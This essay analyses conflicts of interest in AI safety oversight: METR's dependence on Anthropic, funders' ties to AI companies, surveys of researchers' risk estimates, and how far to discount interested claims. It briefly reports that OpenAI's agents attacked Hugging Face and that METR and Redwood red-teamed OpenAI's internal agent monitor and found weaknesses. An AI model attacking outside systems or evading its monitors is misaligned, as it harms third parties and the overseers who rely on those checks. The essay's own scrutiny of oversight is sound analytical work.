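Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to stand aside from an audit. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

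METR acknowledged that it might lose future access by criticising the redactions, and criticised them anyway. This is some evidence of independence, but it also shows how much METR depends on the companies' goodwill. RAND could threaten to close when the Air Force tried to control it, but if METR withdrew, Anthropic could continue with evaluators that have fewer rights to publish.

Outside researchers with access have nonetheless produced findings that the companies might not have reached or published on their own. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

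### Claims that proved too high or too low

Two well-known claims about AI's power were premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The industry as a whole did not reach that level in time. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, so the forecast was mainly too early.

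Companies' claims about their own precautions have proved too reassuring. Anthropic thought its weapons filters were working during a gap that lasted eleven months, and thought its test systems were isolated when they were connected to the internet. The known errors in its two Risk Reports also made the danger look smaller. Errors that all go in the same direction suggest a bias, as do the repeated worst cases on Kaufmann's list. But there are only a few cases, and reviewers of a safety report look harder for false reassurance than for false alarm.

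Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low, even those from people with no model to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces estimates of the speedup at Anthropic from at least 1.5 times in one system card that autumn, to about 1.7 in another, to METR's 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These mistakes, like those in the CIA's 1960 missile forecasts, are hard to attribute to a sponsor's commercial interest. Greenblatt and METR lacked the internal data and could infer little from public models about how quickly the unreleased ones were improving.

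## Which way do the interests of AI safety funders pull?

A few very rich donors provide most of the money for outsiders to examine AI companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood runs on a $36.6 million grant that Coefficient Giving awarded it in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient, known until that month as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work outside the companies.

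Critics suspect AI safety funders of two opposite biases, and some funders have reasons for both. A funder whose mission depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to support researchers who find the danger large, while one whose wealth is in an AI company's shares has a reason to treat that company leniently.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the money Coefficient Giving gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

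The table shows the largest funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants.

| Funder | Source of money | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
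| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are estimates. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double what it had moved by June. The *Bulletin* also puts Coefficient's 2025 grants about $50 million above Coefficient's own figure, apparently because it counts two grant programmes in full. Some money may be counted twice, since funders give through each other. Governments contribute less. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million alignment research programme and lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the programme's backers.

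The funders in the table expected to spend about $1.8 billion in 2026, about what Anthropic took in every ten days that summer. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale and had committed about $800 billion to computing. Anthropic's spending on safety would be a fairer comparison, but the company dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its computing power.

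### Reasons to find danger, and reasons to go easy

Coefficient's leaders look wiser if AI is dangerous. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that its early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient". About 70 of its staff work on AI safety, and they would have less to do if the danger turned out to be small.

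This pull is weaker than it looks. Berger described the original case for funding AI safety as a low probability of an enormous outcome, so the case doesn't depend on researchers thinking a catastrophe is likely. Coefficient could also move its money. It expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of which will go to global health charities. If AI proved harmless, Moskovitz and Tuna could buy more malaria nets, but the AI staff would need other work.

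The ties that might make funders lenient go back almost a decade. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and that Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

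The Amodeis and five colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round that May. Anthropic's announcement also listed as investors Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). So people or organisations behind five of the seven funders in the table invested in Anthropic at the start, though they may since have sold some of their shares. By February 2025 Anthropic had hired Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. A year later he led the revision of its safety policy that dropped the promise to pause.

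In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit. A spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The transfer removed personal profit, the most obvious motive for leniency. But the non-profit is meant to reinvest the returns, so it will have more to spend on good causes if Anthropic prospers, which still gives someone who cares about those causes a reason to want the share price to rise.

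### Anthropic's own donors

All seven of Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. The founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offering price of $83 in November 2026, the pledge was therefore worth

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion,

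which matches the figure the Associated Press reported. Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

The pledge is not legally binding. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls it a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, which nobody can enforce either.

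Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is firmer, because the company has already put in 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, worth roughly $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the match at up to three to one. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Some donors will prefer global health or animal welfare, and at least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children. But even a small share would transform the field, since one per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

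The value of the pledge rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used a newer private share price. The pledge's value reached $112 billion in November, though no founder had promised a larger percentage. TNW concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A group that hopes for this money would be worse off if its findings lowered the share price.

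Anthropic's revised safety policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits best placed to do such reviews. He has also argued for safety measures that don't slow companies down. Employees who sincerely share that view could fund only work that Anthropic finds acceptable, leaving little money for groups that campaign to halt AI development.

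### One grant from start to finish

Both pulls are visible in the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, $160 million approved in 2026 for Resolution. This new organisation wants to use AI to develop mathematical theory about alignment faster and to test the results by experiment.

Resolution's founders proposed this programme, and Coefficient granted it more money than any AI safety project before it. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient increasingly chooses topics itself. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* listed gaps that staff wanted somebody to fill, such as better security for AI models. Staff also closed an open call for proposals so that they could spend more time recruiting people for projects they had chosen, according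 to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

In August 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, and three others gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a small research group, through a programme that lets selected individuals award grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, which seeks money for the same programme, says Timaeus later merged with Resolution. The grant shows how few people decide what the field studies, though there is no sign that Hubinger, who has publicly warned of extinction, was protecting his employer.

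Resolution's hiring favours people who already think the danger is urgent. In its announcement, Resolution invites applications from theorists who agree "with the need to move quickly on alignment", and says of the early arrival of superintelligence, "This is bad!" Resolution has good reason to want staff who believe in its work, but this is still the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner modelled.

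The terms of the grant leave the researchers fairly free. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, but none depends on what the researchers find. They say they would also value evidence that alignment is very hard. Either solving the problem or showing that it is harder than people thought would justify the grant. A finding that the problem hardly matters would be awkward, and people who expect that answer are unlikely to apply.

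Resolution is too new to have had its grant renewed, but Coefficient's other decisions suggest what earns a renewal. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and mentioned the Hugging Face investigation as an example of Redwood's work. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch had received over the previous four years. So a group can investigate OpenAI closely and still get a larger grant. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so this doesn't show whether Coefficient would reward an equally close investigation of Anthropic.

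For now Coefficient is Resolution's only funder, so Resolution depends on Coefficient more than RAND did on the Air Force. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth from Anthropic's share sale. Its next funders may therefore own large stakes in the companies whose models it studies.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic at a time when safety groups that received or hoped for money from the company's shareholders had the most reason to keep quiet. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the centre published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's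 newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin 2026) sets out the centre's three charges against Anthropic: it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, it dropped its promise to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's own documents give good support for the first two. The third is fair about SB 1047 in 2024 but leaves out the company's endorsement of SB 53 a year later.

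Most of the safety campaigners who signed had little to lose. They included leaders of PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March Transformer had predicted that these groups would get little from Anthropic's shareholders, because the groups want AI development to slow down or stop. Several other signatories have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar.

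Geoffrey Irving's signature is harder to explain by self-interest. He is Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist, so he was criticising a company whose shareholders might soon fund his organisation. His main funder also has family and financial ties to Anthropic. He already had the Coefficient grant, but he risked losing later ones.

The centre once depended on the same funder. Open Philanthropy's grant records show several million dollars for it in both 2022 and 2023. That early support evidently did not stop the centre from speaking out about Anthropic. The grants don't show who pays for the centre's work now, or whether Coefficient would fund a campaign like this one.

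The website names about a hundred signatories and lists none as working for METR, Redwood or Epoch. This may be the silence that critics predict, but there are other explanations. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see its internal data, and an evaluator that signs a judgement of a company will find it hard to look impartial afterwards. METR had also criticised Anthropic's risk reports and redactions in detail two weeks earlier, which probably embarrassed the company more than another signature would have.

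Some former allies who spoke to Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) were harsher than the statement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was still trying to make AI companies compete on safety.

### Groups that didn't get the money

A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic could decline to fund the company's critics, and outsiders would seldom notice. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might also have thought that her protests would not work, or that its money would do more good elsewhere.

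Good Ventures withdrew funding from some of the most alarmed people in the field. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (Todd, 2025) lists the community around the website LessWrong and MIRI among several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later signed the statement. This is difficult to reconcile with the theory that safety funders reward whoever finds the most danger.

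It fits the charge of protecting Anthropic only a little better. Good Ventures also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could suffer, and Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from either decision. Concern for the donors' reputation would explain all three cuts more simply. The cuts were also not permanent for everyone. In 2026 Moskovitz helped pay for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme announced by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

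Tallinn's record is also evidence that investors sometimes fund work that goes against the interests of their shares. The priorities of his Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. Most of these would cost Anthropic money. However, his fund is small compared with Coefficient, and a group that Coefficient turns down has few other funders to approach.

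In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged that they controlled "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and wanted other donors to "correct our blind spots". They added that Good Ventures declines some grants they think are outstanding, and that many of their best grantees don't want to get most of their money from a single funder. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, but that was only about a fifth of its total and covered every cause.

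Berger also denies serving Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that philanthropy has to pay for scrutiny because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. That is a good reason to fund scrutiny, but it doesn't address Elmore's objection to which groups get the money.

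### Rules on disclosure and recusal

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their judgement, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends and former employers. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend that the employee tell the other approvers about a conflict, that an independent reviewer look at the grant, or that the employee withdraw. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

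These rules are sensible, but they apply to staff. The public summary contains no rule about what Moskovitz and Tuna own, and staff disclose their conflicts to colleagues rather than to the public. The safeguards also have less time to work than before. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him.

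Grantees' rules on accepting money vary more. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and FAR AI, another research group, had no published policies on donations from AI company employees.

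The journalists who report these conflicts also have conflicts of their own. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article that includes Elmore's accusation. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, accepts no donations from the leading AI companies or, for now, from their employees.

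## Do people with more at stake in AI report more danger, or less?

Someone who can test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour could work for Anthropic and own some of its shares, or work for a non-profit funded by grants. In theory, owning the shares gives that person a reason to report less danger, and depending on grants gives them a reason to report more.

The companies have far more money to offer. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, Nolan reports, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion, so one millionth of the company is worth about $1 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had about $2 million in equity at stake there, according to Alexander. People with holdings like these lose money if governments or customers decide that AI is too dangerous.

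Employers also control access to unreleased models and decide what their researchers may publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". He also said that the company's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

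People who raise the alarm about AI can gain grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving, jobs at safety organisations and a large audience. Kokotajlo later started a non-profit that warns about AI, and Jacob Coxon became famous within two days of resigning from Anthropic.

Safety researchers inside the companies have interests on both sides. They hold shares that gain value when a model sells, but their jobs exist because the model might be dangerous. Those jobs have not been very secure. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. The Next Web reports that the company's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that OpenAI disbanded Superalignment's successor in February 2026 after 16 months.

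### What surveys show about employers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2024 it got answers from 1,580 of them, according to its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question asks how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. One asks about the risk in general, another only about humans failing to control AI, and a third only about the next hundred years.

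Alexander reports that more than half of the respondents in 2024 put the chance at 10% or higher, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question.

Most people who receive the survey don't answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% among about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, and its invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be especially keen to take part. In 2024 it wrote to tens of thousands of researchers, and probably fewer than one in ten replied.

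In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median risk of at least 5%. This fits Alexander's claim that experts without company ties are just as concerned as those with them, but it is weak support because the two medians could still differ widely, for example 5% and 15%. Company researchers may also have been less likely to answer. In a similar survey from 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the people who replied were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't reply.

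A larger survey from the summer of 2024 found some differences between sectors. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 answers, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as their interests would predict. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4% of academics), and none of them named environmental damage, against 2% of academics. But 9% of researchers in firms worried most about jobs, against 7% of academics, even though job losses are an awkward subject for companies that sell automation.

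One of their questions comes close to a direct test of financial interest. AI companies save a great deal of money if they can train models on other people's writing and pictures without permission. Yet 43% of researchers in industry and 47% of academics said companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The difference was not statistically significant, so working in industry seems to have had little influence on this opinion. However, many of the industry researchers' employers use AI without training large models, and would save little from free data.

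Interviews with people closer to the leading AI companies show a difference in the opposite direction. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI progress would become explosive.

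This could be self-interest, since a company whose AI will soon improve itself sounds like a good investment. But the company researchers had also seen models and internal results that the academics had not. A year later, METR estimated a doubling of speed at Anthropic. That is well short of an explosion, but so far the people with shares look closer to right than the sceptics.

Expert panels do little to answer this question because they include so few AI company employees. Of the 227 people who stated their employer for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, only nine worked at a leading AI company.

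No survey of AI researchers seems to have measured their financial stake by asking about shares, pay or grants. Whether they work in industry or academia is a poor substitute for that information. A professor may own shares in an AI company or rely on one for computing power, while a programmer at a bank may count as "industry" and gain nothing if people think AI is safe. Everyone in the field also benefits to some extent from its growth. Even so, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

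### Surveyors have views too

Over half of respondents to AI Impacts' large 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In the other large survey from that year, O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk.

These results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. But both groups got the kind of answer that suited them from the questions they asked. AI Impacts studies extreme risks, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) discloses that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded AI Impacts' 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work on responsible innovation at University College London, present their result as a corrective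 to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

Grace answers the charge of pleasing funders by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. That is a fair answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, but it matters less if a funder chose AI Impacts because it already asked about extinction, just as the heart-drug companies chose researchers who already used the quick measure.

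Each team also criticises the other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%) and 4,260 gave answers that were analysed (about 4%). AI Impacts' own rate of 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison.

The wording of a survey question can affect answers more than any difference between employers found so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the median date researchers gave for machines matching human work moved by more than 69 years when the question was about "full automation of labor" instead of machines performing most professions as well as a typical person.

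### Worry as a reason to join the field

Safety researchers mostly chose their field because they were already worried about AI. If the same argument convinces a hundred people to change careers, their shared worry is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Researchers may have learned a great deal since, and some of it may have confirmed their fears, but a poll cannot separate what they learned from what they already believed.

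This effect can be large in an audience that chose to attend a talk on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of one such audience at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI, but neither difference seems likely to explain a tenfold gap.

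AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. About 10% chose the highest option, which described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk of 5%, the same as all respondents together, so safety enthusiasts did not produce the overall median.

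*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who have barely thought about a question are not reliable authorities on it. Learning about AI safety probably makes people worry, and worried people are probably also more likely to learn about it, but a survey taken at a single moment can't show how much each effect contributes.

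### People who spoke against their own interest

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him his equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His willingness to risk the money is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that 80% is the right number.

Coxon gave up less than some reports implied, because he did not yet own any shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees receive shares only after six months, and he left after four. Still, someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited another two months. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

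He still owns shares in OpenAI, his former employer. A warning that hurt only Anthropic might have made him richer by helping its competitor, but he accused the whole industry of acting irresponsibly, according to Huamani (2026). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals. He feared that competition would force it to do so later, and said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead. His admission about Anthropic weakened his own case, so it deserves more credit than an accusation would have.

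Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. He has put the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Alexander counts him among experts with no ties to a large AI company, but that was true only after he resigned. Axios notes that researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably already had their shares, so leaving probably cost them less than it cost Coxon.

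Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Bengio had no such company and is worried. Money seems to predict opinion among these three, but LeCun was already dismissing fears of extinction when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so his new company did not create that view. Someone who thinks AI is safe is also more likely to start an AI company. LeCun had an interest in reassuring people in both jobs, so we can't tell from his consistency what he would have thought without that interest.

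Some people who warn about AI danger still work at AI companies. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Most signatories presumably own shares in their employers.

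Their signatures show that people with a stake in AI can still worry about it. But they gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning. They did not ask any of their employers to slow down alone, and they explained that competition makes this hard.

### OpenAI's dismissals

An employee who resigns shows what they were willing to give up. If the employer fires them instead, outsiders have to establish the reason before they can treat the firing as possible evidence of what the employer wouldn't tolerate.

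On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job.

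Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule about confidential information while trying to tell an evaluator something important, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. About a month later, OpenAI agreed to let METR work inside the company as one of its assessors, so it was not opposed to working with METR. Without the investigation's findings and the messages, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have treated a similar breach on a harmless subject the same way.

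Whatever the reason, the dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to say. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, OpenAI's remaining staff are more worried than they now say in public. But the researchers could be wrong about their former colleagues, and they have an obvious interest in presenting the dismissals as an attack on dissent.

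### Leavers and stayers

Comparing people who left the companies with people who stayed would not reveal the effect of money either. Imagine a company with 100 researchers. Half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and half put it at 25%, so the average is 15%. One in fifty of the calm researchers resigns, and so does one in five of the worried ones. The 11 leavers now have an average estimate of about 23% and the 89 stayers have one of 14%. (These numbers are invented.)

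Nobody changed their mind in this calculation, though a journalist who interviewed both groups might conclude that the company's shares had made the stayers complacent, or that leaving had freed the others to see the danger. As long as most people stay, the leavers' average differs from the original much more than the stayers' average does. Here the stayers' average is only one percentage point below the original, while the leavers' is eight points above it.

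Hiring may bias the employees who stay more than their equity does. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they would probably have been more worried than other researchers even if the company had paid them entirely in cash. A company that hired people who found such worries silly would have a less worried workforce. We couldn't learn how dangerous AI is from either workforce, and comparing them would mostly show whom each company had hired.

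### Asking the same people twice

A better test would follow the same researchers over several years and record their estimates before and after their stake in AI changed. It would also need a comparison group, because news about AI changes everyone's opinion. Suppose academics who join an AI company raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 12%, while similar academics who stay at their universities raise theirs from 10% to 16%. The first group became more worried, but joining a company seems to have lowered its estimate by four points compared with what it would otherwise have been:

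(12 − 10) − (16 − 10) = −4

Even this could mislead, because some people change their minds before they change jobs, as Coxon did. Researchers would need several estimates from before each move. A new job also brings new information, so someone who joins Anthropic and becomes less worried may have been influenced by the shares, or may have seen evidence that its safety measures work.

The best cases would therefore be those where a person's wealth changes but their job and knowledge don't. Anthropic's rules create some. Employees get their first shares after six months, so a confidential survey could compare their estimates of the danger shortly before and after that date. In spring 2027, many employees will be able to sell most of their shares for the first time, and those who sell will have less to lose if the company fails. If estimates rose among sellers but not among colleagues who kept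 their shares, that would suggest that owning the shares had kept the sellers' estimates lower, unless they sold because they were growing more worried.

AI Impacts already repeats nearly identical questions in each survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that questions the same experts over time. Either could also ask respondents roughly how much of their wealth and income depends on AI companies or on safety grants. The answers would have to be confidential, because employees who feared for their jobs might otherwise give the estimate their employer wanted. Confidentiality would not remove motivated reasoning, though, since volunteers in the company-valuation experiment stayed biased even in private.

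## How far should a claim be discounted because its source gains from it?

Anyone who hears a warning from Anthropic or a reassurance from Meta has to decide how much of it to believe, knowing that the company has a stake in the answer.

Logicians regard it as a mistake to dismiss a claim because it serves the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls this the circumstantial ad hominem. For example, if industrialists publish studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law, the studies may still be sound even though the industrialists wanted that result. Similarly, the Air Force would have wanted more bombers whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred, so its wishes were no evidence about the number.

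A speaker's conduct is also poor evidence about the danger. A neighbour who never exercises can still be right that exercise is good for you. Karpf suggested that Dario Amodei would delay Anthropic's share sale if he were worried enough. Whether he delays it may be a fair test of how worried he is, but it can't show how dangerous AI is.

Motive starts to matter when the listener cannot inspect the evidence. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer. Nobody can retrace its search through the possible moves, so players who trust its advice do so because they understand how the program works. Readers of METR's study of Anthropic are in a similar position, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. They can only ask how METR reached its conclusion and who could have influenced it.

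The philosopher Kevin Klement argues that a belief's origin is far more likely to be a good reason for accepting it than for rejecting it. One explanation may be that a bad source takes away a reason to believe a claim without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Someone who stopped trusting the Air Force's missile counts should have gone back to what they thought before hearing them, not concluded that the Soviets had no missiles.

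### What a warning is worth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree and measure it with Bayes's rule. To apply the rule to a warning, a listener multiplies their initial odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

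In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A source that gains from alarm has a 90% chance of warning about the danger if it is real and a 60% chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real. The source would warn about roughly 90 of those and 540 of the other 900, so 90 of its 630 warnings, or about 14%, would be correct.

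Now suppose the source loses from alarm, and warns with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not, a ratio of 8. This source would give only 85 warnings, of which 40, or about 47%, would be correct. The table also includes a disinterested expert, and shows what the listener should conclude if each source stays silent.

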